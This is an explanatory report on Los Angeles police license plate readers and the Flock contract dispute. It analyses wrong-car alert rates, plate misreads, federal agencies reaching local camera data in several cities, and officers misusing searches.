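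The department does somewhat more to check its own staff. Its technology bureau reviews search terms each month, but doesn't formally document the results and isn't looking for misconduct. Its Audit Division has published one audit of the system, in 2022. Because officers type case details into free-form boxes, the records are inconsistent and hard to audit. At the inspector general's request, the bureau also searched the Flock and Motorola logs for "ICE" and "immigration" and reported no results, but the request didn't cover other agencies in the Department of Homeland Security.

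He recommended yearly audits for LAPD personnel but not for the 15 partners, so the commission's July vote did not address auditing the partners.

### What the LAPD asked Flock to accept

Gialamas told reporters that the "sticking point" was who owned the data and what happened to it after collection, according to The Record. The department sought terms that would have reversed much of what it had previously accepted. It wanted to own the data and metadata, although the 2023 clause had left the rights with Flock, and to ban AI training, which the loan agreement had allowed with anonymized data. It also wanted Flock to get written permission before sharing, viewing or analyzing the data, a requirement similar to Motorola's clause but broader.

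The department also wanted clear terms on breach notification, CALÓ News reported. The civil penalties for improper sharing may be the most important change. Without a set penalty, the city might have to prove in court how much an improper disclosure had cost it, which is difficult when most of the harm falls on drivers.

These terms would leave some problems unsolved. As Rogelberg describes it, the ownership clause covers data that Flock's cameras collect, so Axon's license plate reads would need separate protection. A contract with Flock also would not stop a partner agency from misusing a search that the LAPD had allowed.

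Flock responded in general terms, saying in a statement quoted by Percy that plate readers should come with "strong privacy protections, strict auditability, and clear oversight". It also said it had been working with the LAPD on limits to data access. Since Flock already tells customers that they own their data, ownership alone should have been easy to agree on. The AI training ban and the penalties were probably harder, because they would restrict Flock's product development and expose it to costs. Flock didn't say in its July statements whether it would accept either one.

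## How often did alerts point Los Angeles officers to the wrong car?

In August and September 2025, LAPD officers confirmed 161 alerts, or two to three a day, as correct plate matches, but the cars turned out not to be stolen. The alerts came from Axon cameras inside police cars, not from Flock's cameras on poles, although several news reports blamed Flock. Nobody knows how often alerts were wrong overall, because the LAPD's records don't show what happened after most of them.

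### What the inspector general examined

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General set out to measure how the LAPD's plate readers affected stolen car recoveries, arrests and crime. It asked for the hot list alerts from those two months and how officers had responded to them.

Only Axon's application could supply data on how often alerts pointed officers to the wrong car. When an in-car camera raises an alert, the officer can mark the match as correct or incorrect and choose one action from a menu, such as "arrest – felony" or "not stolen". If the officer chooses nothing, the application records "no action taken". Motorola's roof readers don't record these responses, and the review has no results for alerts from any pole camera, so it didn't test Flock's alerts.

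| What the Axon records showed | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts | About 50,180 |
| Different plates | 5,911 |
| Match confirmed, no action recorded | 4,575 |
| Match confirmed, but the recorded action was wrong | 1,182 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Match confirmed, but the vehicle was not stolen | 161 |
| Stolen plates found on vehicles not reported stolen | 24 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68, with 74 arrests |
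| Pursuits | 9 |

There were more than eight alerts for each plate, partly because several police cars often respond to the same scene and each one scans the wanted car. Officers in those cars can also record different actions for the same incident, which led to 1,182 inaccurate entries in the review.

The inspector general's staff checked the arrests more carefully than the other results, using body camera recordings and police reports. Most of the charges were for stealing a vehicle or taking one without the owner's consent. In 46 of the 68 stops, officers used "high-risk" tactics, which typically means calling for backup and a helicopter, drawing their weapons and ordering people out of the car. All nine pursuits ended in arrests, including one in which officers forced a suspect to the ground.

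The 46 high-risk stops all ended in arrests, so they can't tell us how officers treated the drivers of cars that weren't stolen.

### The 161 alerts were not Flock's

As news outlets repeated the story, some mistakenly attributed all 161 alerts to Flock. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* covered the end of the Flock agreement and reported the 161 alerts, but explained that the department used three vendors. The Record then cited 404 Media when it claimed that Flock had wrongly identified the 161 cars as stolen. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* also credited Flock with the 337 recoveries and used both numbers to calculate an error rate for the company.

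Biometric Update was more careful than the original story and warned readers not to attribute the 161 alerts exclusively to Flock. The warning should have gone further, because it left open the possibility that some of the alerts came from Flock, while the inspector general's summary describes all of these results as coming from in-car alerts.

404 Media and Straight Arrow News also reported that police had pulled over all 161 drivers. The inspector general wrote only that "subsequent investigations" found the vehicles were not stolen. Some of those investigations were probably traffic stops, and he warned that inaccurate records could lead to wrongful detentions. Officers could also have cleared a car by checking its record on the patrol car's computer, or by looking at it while it was parked and empty. He didn't report how many of the 161 cars officers cleared in each way, or how many drivers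 they detained.

### One in three, or one in 37?

The most widely repeated error rate is 32.3 percent. Futurism, quoted in Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*, calculated it by dividing the 161 alerts by 498, the sum of those alerts and the 337 recovered vehicles. It concluded that officers had a one-in-three chance of pulling over an innocent person.

The calculation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The 498 includes only alerts where officers recorded that they recovered a stolen vehicle or found that the vehicle wasn't stolen. Neither result requires a traffic stop, and many recovered cars may have been parked and empty.

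The figure is also probably a little high, even for what it measures. The 337 vehicles are those recovered "without incident", and Axon's menu lets officers select only one option. An officer who arrested someone in a stolen car may have recorded an arrest instead of a recovery. Adding all 68 arrest stops to the total would lower the rate to 28.4 percent.

Dividing 161 by all 5,911 plates gives a much lower rate of 2.7 percent, which is roughly the share of plates with alerts that officers looked into and recorded as not stolen. This is probably too low as an error rate because it treats all 4,575 matches with no recorded action as correct. Officers had confirmed that the plate on the car matched the plate in the alert, but the car may no longer have been stolen. Some plates were also on the list for other reasons, such as a missing person, so "not stolen" would not have been a meaningful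 result for them.

The same poor records affect both rates. The three largest groups of confirmed matches that did not end in a recovery or arrest (4,575, 1,182 and 161) add up to 5,918, seven more than the number of plates, and adding the recoveries brings the total to 6,255. Some incidents must therefore appear in more than one group, and some of the 161 alerts may have been for the same car. The inspector general cautioned that the data could not be considered a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

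It would be more useful for drivers to know how often stops based on alerts turn out to be mistakes. The LAPD has no such figure, but Oak Park, Illinois, which used Flock cameras, reported that 15 of 32 stops of vehicles listed as stolen were errors caused by inaccurate data in the state's police database (Village of Oak Park, 2024). That is 47 percent, but the sample is small and comes from a different state and a different vendor. It doesn't establish the rate in Los Angeles, though it makes a rate near one in three easier to believe than one near 3 percent.

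### How a recovered car stays on the list

An alert can point to the wrong car in two main ways. The software can misread the plate, or it can read the plate correctly but match it to a record that is wrong or out of date. Officers had confirmed that the plates matched in the 161 alerts, so those alerts were the second kind.

Suppose a woman in Long Beach reports her car stolen, and the Long Beach police add its plate to the state's list. Two weeks later, police in another city find the car and return it to her. The Long Beach police then have to take the plate off the list, but they still haven't when she drives past an LAPD patrol car.

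The camera reads her plate correctly, and the patrol car's computer shows an alert. The officer confirms that the plate on the screen matches the one on the car, then looks up the record, which still lists the car as stolen. The officer has now done what LAPD policy requires and has good reason to believe that the driver is a thief. Unless someone calls Long Beach, officers may not discover the mistake until after they have ordered her out of the car.

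Clearing her in person doesn't fix the record either. The LAPD unit that manages these entries works around the clock, but it can remove only the LAPD's own. Until Long Beach removes the plate, the next patrol car to pass her can get the same alert.

The LAPD told the inspector general that such errors generally happen because another police agency or the vehicle's owner is slow to clear a plate, which the department said it can't control, according to 404 Media. That is plausible, since the state's list includes entries from across California. But the published data doesn't show which agencies entered the 161 plates, so the LAPD could have caused some of the delays itself.

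Flock's chief executive, Langley, makes a similar complaint about the FBI's national list. He told Feder (2026), in *Flock's CEO Faced Me After Its Cameras Led to My Wrongful Stop*, that entries don't have to expire and that police who find a mistake have no good way to report it. He gave the example of a rental company that reports a car stolen when a customer has only returned it late.

A police department can suppress Flock alerts for a plate it knows to be wrong, but other departments will still get them. Langley proposed that when one agency objects to another's entry, the agency behind the entry should have a day or a week to defend it before it disappears. He also suggested that entries expire after seven or 30 days unless police renew them. This would clear out many old records, but police could lose track of cars that are still missing if they forgot to renew the entries.

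Langley has an obvious interest in blaming the FBI's list, but the Los Angeles data supports him on this point, because the same kind of error turned up with a competitor's cameras. It also happened in Hercules, California, in 2018, with a reader from Vigilant, now part of Motorola. Police had recovered a stolen rental car but failed to update the hot list. The reader flagged the car, and officers held the driver and his brother at gunpoint, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026).

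### How often the software misreads a plate

The review doesn't give a misread rate for Los Angeles. Officers could mark an alert as incorrect, but the inspector general didn't publish how many times they did.

The best measured rate comes from Roseville, a city near Sacramento. The Roseville Police Department examined 1,427 Flock alerts for stolen vehicles and vehicles linked to felonies. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71 percent. The alerts were from 2023 and 2024, according to a Business Insider investigation quoted by Slashdot.

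Roseville's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Flock's accuracy claims, which have ranged from 93 to 99 percent, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. Those claims cover all the plates a camera reads, while Roseville's figure covers only the alerts. Very few passing cars are wanted, so even a fairly accurate camera can produce mostly false alerts.

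Suppose a million cars pass a set of cameras and 50 of them are wanted. If the software reads 96 percent of plates correctly, it will catch about 48 of the wanted cars and misread about 40,000 plates. If one in 400 of those misreadings matches a plate on the hot list, police will get about 100 false alerts, and about two-thirds of their alerts will be wrong.

Flock's cameras may also read fewer than 96 percent of plates correctly. Business Insider described the company's 96 percent figure as the share of individual characters that the cameras read correctly in optimal conditions. If so, and if errors in different characters are independent, the cameras would read all seven characters of a typical California plate correctly only about 75 percent of the time.

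Flock said Roseville's setup was unusual. The city used older hardware and had placed its cameras higher and farther from traffic than the company typically recommends. The cameras also photographed only the backs of vehicles, to avoid capturing faces. Flock's own analysis found other causes, including trees or plate frames that hid part of a plate and software that confused similar characters, such as "N" and "V". One driver's car set off six false alerts because the software kept reading a 9 as an 8.

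These details are a good reason not to apply the 71 percent to Los Angeles or to Flock's customers in general. They don't support Langley's much stronger claim, in his interview with Feder, that officers question "less than one in a million" alerts. He explained that Flock withholds an alert when the software isn't confident about every character. But Roseville alone had 1,011 misreads, so a rate of one in a million would mean Flock sent more than a billion alerts over the same period with no misreads anywhere else. Langley was describing the system in 2026, and it may have improved since 2024. Flock says Roseville's results are now significantly better, but the police there dispute this. Carscoops (2026) reported in August that Roseville police still used the system and valued it for solving crimes.

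### Wrongful stops outside Los Angeles

Roseville's police department said none of its misreads led to a stop or an arrest. But in Toledo, Ohio, officers held Brandon Upchurch at gunpoint in April 2024 after a Flock camera read a 7 on his plate as a 2. A police dog mauled him, and he spent several hours in jail. He said he lost his job and his home because of his injuries, and he settled a lawsuit against the city and an officer for $35,000.

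A more complicated case began in Los Angeles County, where someone reported after a photo shoot that a New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, was missing from one of Jaguar Land Rover's cars. The national database entry listed the plate as stolen instead of lost and left out the two small digits in the middle. In June 2026, Flock cameras in Plymouth, Minnesota, matched "34 DTM" to a Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM, which the journalist Joel Feder was driving for a review. Feder recounts in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* that police followed the alerts for days, then boxed him and his wife in with four cars.

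Feder first thought the LAPD had made the entry, but the report had gone to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, a separate agency, according to Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops*. Soon afterward, police stopped another car journalist in a Range Rover with the plate 34 08 DTM.

Flock's spokesman said the software had correctly found the characters it was looking for, but it had ignored two digits on the plate. The bad entry was the first mistake, but a system that read the whole plate could have told the officers it had found only a partial match. The officers also had a photo showing all seven characters and didn't act on the difference.

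The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, has collected 37 incidents from news reports and court records, most of them involving Flock. In nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases it first analyzed, officers pointed guns at people before realizing the mistake. About a third of those cases began with a machine error, and the rest began when people entered the wrong information or misunderstood what the system showed. The list can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many stops began with an alert. It also leaves out readers mounted on vehicles, so it would miss any wrongful stop caused by the cameras that produced the 161 alerts. It does include Roseville, where police reported no wrongful stop.

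Roseville's procedure can catch both kinds of error. A dispatcher compares the photo with the plate on the hot list, which should expose a misread, and then calls the agency that made the entry to ask whether it still wants the car. An officer who finds the car must read the plate again and confirm it with the dispatcher. The LAPD requires officers only to "attempt to verify" a record before a stop. 404 Media wrote that officers often don't verify records, but the inspector general published no figures on how often they did.

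Copying Roseville would be harder for a department the size of the LAPD. Roseville averaged about two of these alerts a day, while the LAPD's in-car cameras averaged more than 800, for at least 97 different plates. Calling about every plate would take a lot of staff time, but the department could limit the calls to cars that officers plan to stop.

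## How did federal agencies get to search local cameras?

Federal agents got data from local Flock cameras in three ways. Some police departments gave them direct access. Others had opened their cameras to a network that included federal agencies, sometimes without knowing it. When federal agents had no access of their own, local officers sometimes ran searches for them.

Audit logs prove that these searches happened, but they don't record what the searches found. None of the cases below connects a logged search to a particular arrest.

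### Three routes in Washington State

The most systematic evidence comes from *Leaving the Door Wide Open*, an October 2025 report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights. In July 2025 the researchers sent public records requests to 48 Washington law enforcement agencies that used Flock, and 35 had supplied records by publication. The requests covered each agency's list of organizations it shared cameras with, the log of its own officers' searches, and the log of outside organizations' searches of its cameras. An organization that appears in the last log but not on the sharing list gained access some other way.

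Several cities refused to hand over the logs. Five of them, including Everett and Kent, argued that the logs weren't public records because the police had never reviewed them. Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run the reports, so no records existed. These answers suggest that some departments had not been checking who searched their cameras.

At least eight agencies shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025, an arrangement the researchers call the "front door". At least ten others had not, but Border Patrol searches still appeared in their logs (the "back door"). Dozens of Border Patrol users ran thousands of searches between May 9 and August 24, 2025, giving reasons such as "immigration", "narcotics trafficking" and "targeting".

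The "side door" is a search by a local officer on a federal agent's behalf. On May 23, 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. Kent police entered "HSI assist", meaning Homeland Security Investigations. That agency traditionally worked on crimes such as trafficking, but the government moved most of its investigators to deportation work in 2025. Officers in other states also cited immigration in thousands of searches that included Washington cameras.

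A department's sharing list was a poor guide to who could search its cameras, as these examples from the researchers' data show.

| Agency | Out-of-state agencies on its list | Border Patrol on its list | Border Patrol searches in its log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenatchee police | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centralia police | Yes | No | Yes |
| Renton police | No | No | Yes |
| Prosser police | No | No | Yes |
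| Kittitas County sheriff | Yes | No | No |
| Olympia police | No | No | No |

The researchers found only three agencies with no Border Patrol or immigration-related searches in their logs. They suggested that all three had let only agencies in Washington State search their data, but their table shows that one of the three, Kittitas County, shared with agencies outside the state. Its log also covered only one month. The Border Patrol searched Renton's and Prosser's data, though neither listed any outside agencies.

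The most likely explanation is that the lists left out network lookup, the setting that opens a department's cameras to many agencies at once. Renton's report named 91 organizations that shared data with the city, but its officers' searches covered as many as 6,511 networks. A department could turn on the national version by checking a box, but the records didn't show which Washington departments had done so. Sinclair (2025) reported that SeaTac's police chief told his city council the feature was meant for following suspects across state lines.

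Even direct sharing wasn't always deliberate. Police in Auburn and Lakewood, two of the eight agencies that had shared directly, said they didn't know the Border Patrol had access until the researchers told them, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. Renton's police said the same. An employee may have accepted a sharing request without the chief's knowledge, so an enabled sharing setting doesn't prove that the city agreed to share.

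### Flock's pilot with federal agencies

In June 2025, Langley said of sharing, "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." According to Michigan Public (2026), Flock admitted two months later to the Denver television station 9News that it had run a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to logs from three police departments described in 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. That was about the size of the network Flock was advertising at the time. One of the three departments said it did not know it was sharing with CBP.

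Flock first said that CBP had sent sharing requests to individual departments and that many had accepted. That would explain the direct sharing in Washington state, but not the searches of ten departments that had no direct sharing, or the searches that covered nearly the whole network. Flock then conceded that it had "communicated poorly" and "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". It paused its pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations and moved federal agencies into a separate category, outside the statewide and national lookups.

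Flock has also said repeatedly that it has no contract with ICE or any other federal immigration agency, including in June 2026 to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags*. That may well be accurate, but it doesn't settle whether those agencies had access to local cameras. CBP searched them through a pilot, and ICE could get results from a local officer without any relationship with Flock.

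The Washington researchers left open whether the Border Patrol got access through a channel that Flock had created or through a lookup setting that police had themselves turned on. The Los Angeles inspector general nevertheless wrote that the researchers had traced federal access to the pilot.

### Illinois and Evanston

The pilot caused the most trouble in Illinois, where the law restricts sharing plate data for immigration enforcement. Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias began looking into Flock in June 2025, after a Texas sheriff's search for a woman who had recently had an abortion included cameras in a Chicago suburb, according to *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says* (Adams, 2025). His office then checked how a sample of 12 local police agencies shared data, WAND reported.

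On August 25, Giannoulias announced that the audit had found CBP using Illinois cameras. He called this a violation of state law and ordered Flock to end the access. *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* (2025) points out that he didn't say CBP had been looking for immigration-related information. Flock's spokesperson, Holly Beilin, told the Illinois Times that CBP may have used the data for a human trafficking case or something else unrelated to civil immigration enforcement. The public evidence doesn't show why CBP used the cameras.

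Giannoulias also said Flock's leadership hadn't known about the pilot, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. If so, Langley may have believed what he wrote in June about local control, but it would mean that the head of the company didn't know who could search its customers' cameras.

The next day, Evanston, a suburb north of Chicago, turned off all 19 of its Flock cameras and gave notice that it would end its contract on September 26. The city's announcement, *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025), cited the state audit and Flock's admission that it had not set up separate permissions for federal users. Until the contract ended, Evanston's police could still search data that other agencies shared on the network.

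Flock argued that Evanston broke the contract by ending it. The company later reinstalled cameras that the city had ordered it to remove, and the city covered them with plastic sheeting to stop them from photographing plates, according to the Chicago Tribune's *After Evanston fires Flock, it reinstalls license-plate reader, so Evanston covers them*.

Within weeks, Giannoulias's office found that police in Forest Park, another Chicago suburb, had shared plate data with CBP through a system from Motorola, a Flock competitor, and told Motorola to help the department shut off the access, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*. So changing vendors doesn't by itself stop federal agencies from getting local data. The LAPD still uses Motorola readers, though its contract bars the company from releasing data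 without the department's written order.

### Mountain View's two settings

Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, began installing Flock cameras in August 2024 and had 30 by January 2026. Its rules allowed only California agencies approved by the police to search them. A local newspaper's request for the search records in July 2025 helped prompt the police to look more closely, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). But the city says the police department began its audit on its own initiative.

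The police found two problems. The first was a nationwide search setting, active on the city's first camera from August to November 2024. Federal users included the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, two Air Force bases, a recreation area in Nevada and the inspector general of the government's property agency, according to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). None is an immigration agency. The city said Flock had turned on the setting without permission. Flock later noticed the mistake and turned the setting off without telling the police chief, according to KTVU's *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts*.

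The second problem was much larger, but it didn't involve federal agencies. A statewide lookup setting was on for 29 of the 30 cameras until January 5, 2026. Mountain View had approved about 75 agencies to search its data, but The Voice counted more than 250 others, all in California, that searched it roughly 600,000 times between December 2024 and December 2025.

Most of the officers who made the 600,000 searches probably weren't targeting Mountain View. A statewide search covers every camera open to it, and the city's cameras were among thousands. The figure also doesn't show how many searches found a car there. The police blacked out the reasons for the searches before releasing the records, so the newspaper couldn't check them. Chief Mike Canfield said that nothing had "jumped off the page" in an initial review.

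The statewide setting still made federal access easier, because any of those agencies could pass on what it found. Agencies on Mountain View's approved list could do the same. One of them, the police in El Cajon, near San Diego, had made about 7,000 searches. California's attorney general was suing El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. Mountain View removed El Cajon from the list only after the newspaper asked about it.

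The department had been auditing its system regularly, but it mostly checked searches by its own officers, which can't reveal searches by outsiders. "Why wasn't it caught sooner? I couldn't tell you," Canfield told the Voice.

The city couldn't find out whether the federal users' searches had returned any plates, because Flock had not kept the necessary records. Langley had written in 2025 that Flock permanently preserves every search in its customers' logs. Both can be true. The city was able to name the agencies, so Flock seems to have kept the log of searches but not the results.

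On February 2, Canfield turned off all the cameras. He wrote that he no longer had confidence in Flock, apologized for the outside searches and acknowledged that his assurances to residents had proved wrong (Canfield, 2026, *Message Regarding Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Pilot Program*). Three weeks later, the city council voted unanimously to end the contract, according to the Berkeley PAB. Flock told the city it no longer enables sharing outside California.

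### Oxnard's two searches

Later that month, police in Oxnard, on the coast northwest of Los Angeles, suspended their 19 Flock cameras over two searches. The department's audit found that police at a Veterans Affairs medical center in Loma Linda had run both in May 2025. Edhat's *Oxnard police suspend Flock license-plate readers* reports that the searches were for criminal investigations, not immigration enforcement. Oxnard's system received more than five million queries that year, or nearly 14,000 a day, which gives an idea of how often a small city's data is searched from elsewhere.

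Oxnard blamed National Lookup, a nationwide search feature that Flock had enabled even though the department had chosen "California only". That explanation doesn't quite fit, because Loma Linda is in California and Flock says it disabled the feature for the state in March 2025, two months before the searches.

Police in nearby Simi Valley found two searches by the same agency that month and gave a better explanation. The Simi Valley Police Department's *FLOCK Safety Automated License Plate Readers (ALPR) Audit* also mentions the nationwide feature, but adds that Flock had mistakenly grouped the hospital's police, a federal agency, with California's state and local agencies because of their location. The El Cerrito Police Department, hundreds of miles north, also found searches by the Loma Linda hospital police on two days in May. The same few searches probably appeared in logs across the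 state.

The Ventura County Sheriff's Office, which patrols the area around Oxnard, had a far bigger problem. It had turned off National Lookup in June 2023, but its audit found that out-of-state agencies had searched its data more than 364,000 times over four weeks in February and March 2025. This was the "configuration error" that the LAPD's chief mentioned when he ordered an internal audit. In 299 of the searches, or about 0.08 percent, the reason the user typed referred to immigration enforcement. Federal agencies ran some of those searches, and local police in other states ran the rest. The sheriff's office couldn't determine whether any of them returned an image or other data.

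Police in the city of Ventura found that two out-of-state agencies had searched their cameras between March and mid-September 2025, although the department's settings allowed only California agencies. If those dates are right, some out-of-state access continued for months after Flock says it disabled National Lookup and blocked new out-of-state sharing.

Not every check found a leak. The Palo Alto Police Department (2026) reviewed nationwide searches and concluded that outsiders had received none of its data. It found no searches by ICE, CBP or the Department of Homeland Security. It also suggested that someone other than Flock verify the fix, and said Flock was willing to allow this.

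### Dayton's own mistake

In Dayton, the police took the blame themselves. A major who took over the responsible division in October 2025 noticed that the department was sharing far more data than expected. The department cut off agencies outside Ohio in November and later turned off sharing altogether. An internal review then found about 7,100 searches by outside agencies that cited immigration. The department suspended its fixed cameras on May 1, 2026.

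Dayton's policy on sharing license plate data required police to get a commander's approval for each outside agency, get written assurance that the agency wouldn't use the data for immigration enforcement, and notify the city commission. The department hadn't fully followed any of these steps. "It's not a system issue, it's an us issue," said the police chief, Kamran Afzal, in WOSU's *Dayton suspends automated license plate readers after 'egregious' data sharing violations* (2026). WHIO reported that the commander in charge had to choose between resigning and being fired.

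The timing also looks bad for the department's leaders. In January 2026, when Dayton was considering a grant for 27 more cameras, Afzal and a major answered worried residents by pointing to contract terms against immigration searches. The department had known for about three months by then that its sharing was too broad. The contract terms had not prevented immigration searches, though the officials may not yet have found them.

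The searches weren't aimed at Dayton specifically, and the police couldn't confirm that any agency had acted on them. City officials still called the searches "egregious violations of policy" and set aside $30,000 to audit the logs.

City workers also covered all 72 fixed cameras with black trash bags. Officials said the cameras were already inactive and that the bags were meant to reassure residents. 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* instead reported that the city used the bags because the police weren't sure whether the cameras were still on, and the city didn't seem to know whether it was allowed to take them down.

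Columbus, Ohio, published a similar audit in July 2026. It counted up to 15,577 searches that may have been related to immigration, according to WYSO (2026). The city compared this with 19.6 million searches since November 2023, WVXU (2026) reported. That is about 0.08 percent, the same share as in Ventura County.

Both percentages are probably too low. Auditors can identify an immigration search only if the officer typed a reason that reveals it, and many officers type only "investigation" or a case number. However, "ICE" in the reason box doesn't prove that the case was about a person's immigration status, since ICE also handles criminal cases. The counts are most useful as evidence that federal agencies could get local cameras searched this way.

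Columbus had already tried to block searches by purpose, enabling a filter in December 2025 to exclude its cameras from immigration searches. In April it asked Flock to block agencies with 287(g) agreements, under which local officers carry out some federal immigration enforcement. It also withdrew from national sharing. After the audit, Mayor Andrew Ginther ended statewide sharing too. Columbus no longer has to trust the reasons outside officers enter for their searches, but police elsewhere in Ohio can no longer search its cameras even when they have a good reason.

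### Searches for someone else

Even if every federal account is turned off, willing local officers can still run searches for federal agencies. In June 2026, the San Francisco police announced that an audit had found about 300 searches of their Flock network on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. The department said the agencies didn't include ICE or the Department of Homeland Security, and that none of the searches referred to immigration enforcement.

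Flock denied that federal agencies had directly accessed San Francisco's camera system. Piedmont Exedra's *Flock Safety denies that feds directly accessed San Francisco's camera system* (2026) attributes the improper searches to an authorized user, which supports the denial. But this means the safeguards Flock added in 2025 against federal accounts wouldn't have stopped these searches.

Federal agents can ask for such a favor even from officers they don't know well. In June 2025, agents from Homeland Security Investigations and other agencies sent requests for Flock searches to email lists of police officers in Washington state, and officers from several departments ran them, according to a local blog cited by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights. Lisa Femia, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Mountain View Voice that police should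 therefore share their data with as few agencies as possible. Besides auditing searches and punishing misuse, that is the only real defense against an officer with a valid login.

### How the Border Patrol looks for suspicious driving

Most of the searches in these audits started with a vehicle someone was already looking for. The Border Patrol also uses plate data to pick out drivers it had no earlier reason to suspect. An Associated Press investigation in November 2025 described a program in which an algorithm flags vehicles based on where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. Agents may then alert local police, who stop the driver for something minor, such as speeding or failing to signal, and the driver may never learn that the route was the real reason.

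The program draws on the Border Patrol's own cameras and on readers run by other federal agencies, private companies and local police. Access to local networks is valuable to the program because its software needs records of the same car in many places to assess the car's route. The city audits don't show whether the program used any of the cities' plate reads. They count searches and the reasons typed for them, and a system that analyzes movements in bulk could use a city's reads without leaving an entry that mentions immigration.

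### What the LAPD checked

The LAPD reported no side-door searches after its technology bureau, at the inspector general's request, checked the Flock and Motorola logs for "ICE" and "immigration." The result is consistent with the department's denial that it used Flock to help immigration authorities, but the check was too narrow to prove the denial true.

The request covered only ICE. In Washington, a search for the same two words would have found the Yakima County sheriff's searches but missed Kent's "HSI assist" and every Border Patrol search labeled "USBP" or "targeting". It would also miss any search an officer ran as a favor to an agent under an ordinary case number.

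It is also unclear whose searches the bureau examined. The inspector general described the check as a response to fears that police officers were running searches on behalf of federal agencies, and the bureau's regular monthly reviews cover only LAPD personnel. If this check was also limited to LAPD personnel, it couldn't have detected outsiders searching the department's cameras, which Mountain View's police had overlooked in their own system. The inspector general didn't report in his review whether the statewide or national lookup was ever turned on for the 138 Flock cameras in Los Angeles.

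The review dates the check to July 2025 but presents it as a response to concerns heightened by Mountain View's audit, which came out in 2026, so the year may be a typing error. If the year is correct, the check came before almost all the cases described here and couldn't have covered the LAPD's last year with Flock.

The inspector general's account of Mountain View also differs from the city's. He wrote that terms such as "ICE" and "immigration" in the audit suggested that Mountain View's own officers had searched on behalf of federal agencies. The city's statement and Canfield's letter describe outside agencies using settings the police hadn't approved. The inspector general's interpretation may explain why he asked the LAPD to look for suspicious words. Checking for the problem Mountain View described would have meant comparing the agencies that searched the LAPD's cameras with the 15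 it had approved.

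## Have officers misused the searches, and what has Flock changed?

Officers with valid logins have used license plate readers to track wives, ex-girlfriends and romantic rivals, sometimes running thousands of searches. Flock has responded with several rounds of changes. By the end of 2026, it plans to require a case code for every police search and to make every department use software that looks for suspicious patterns. These requirements should make careless misuse much easier to catch, but an officer who enters a plausible reason can still get past most of the safeguards.

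### Counting the cases

The best count of officers accused of misusing license plate searches comes from the Washington Post, which reviewed thousands of pages of police and court records. Authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers, according to a reprint of the investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). In 26 of the cases, investigators and prosecutors said the officers had looked up partners, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 cases, and competing products in the others. By August 13, the Post had confirmed more than a dozen additional cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

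The Institute for Justice compiles a longer list from news reports, public records and tips. The list had more than 140 incidents when it launched on August 12, according to the institute's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). By late 2026, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) listed 279.

The database also includes wrongful stops, cameras whose owners nobody could identify, and cities that shared data too widely, so its total isn't a count of officers. The firm's separate list of wrongful stops had 37 entries. Without those and the entries about cities and cameras, probably a little over 200 accused people remain, including some dispatchers and other civilian staff.

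Flock says officers who misuse the system are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Two hundred people would be about one in 700 users. The true share must be higher, because the list includes only people who were caught. The list also nearly doubled in under four months, probably because departments and reporters had started looking for misuse, not because misuse had doubled.

State totals are even harder to interpret. Jarrett (2026) reported in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* that in late August, 57 of the 170 incidents then in the database were in Georgia. Prosecutors there have charged officers with a specific offense, misuse of a license plate reader system. In Idaho, a sheriff searched for his wife's car hundreds of times and said he was testing the system's reliability. The state's attorney general said he couldn't prosecute misuse of a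 plate reader because Idaho doesn't treat it as a crime in itself. Georgia's high total may reflect its law and its audits more than how often its officers misuse the system.

### What officers did

Michael Steffman, then the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, searched for the plates of his ex-girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. He ran many of the searches between midnight and 4 a.m. and texted Bakely about where she had been. She looked for hidden cameras at home and asked a mechanic three times to check her car for trackers.

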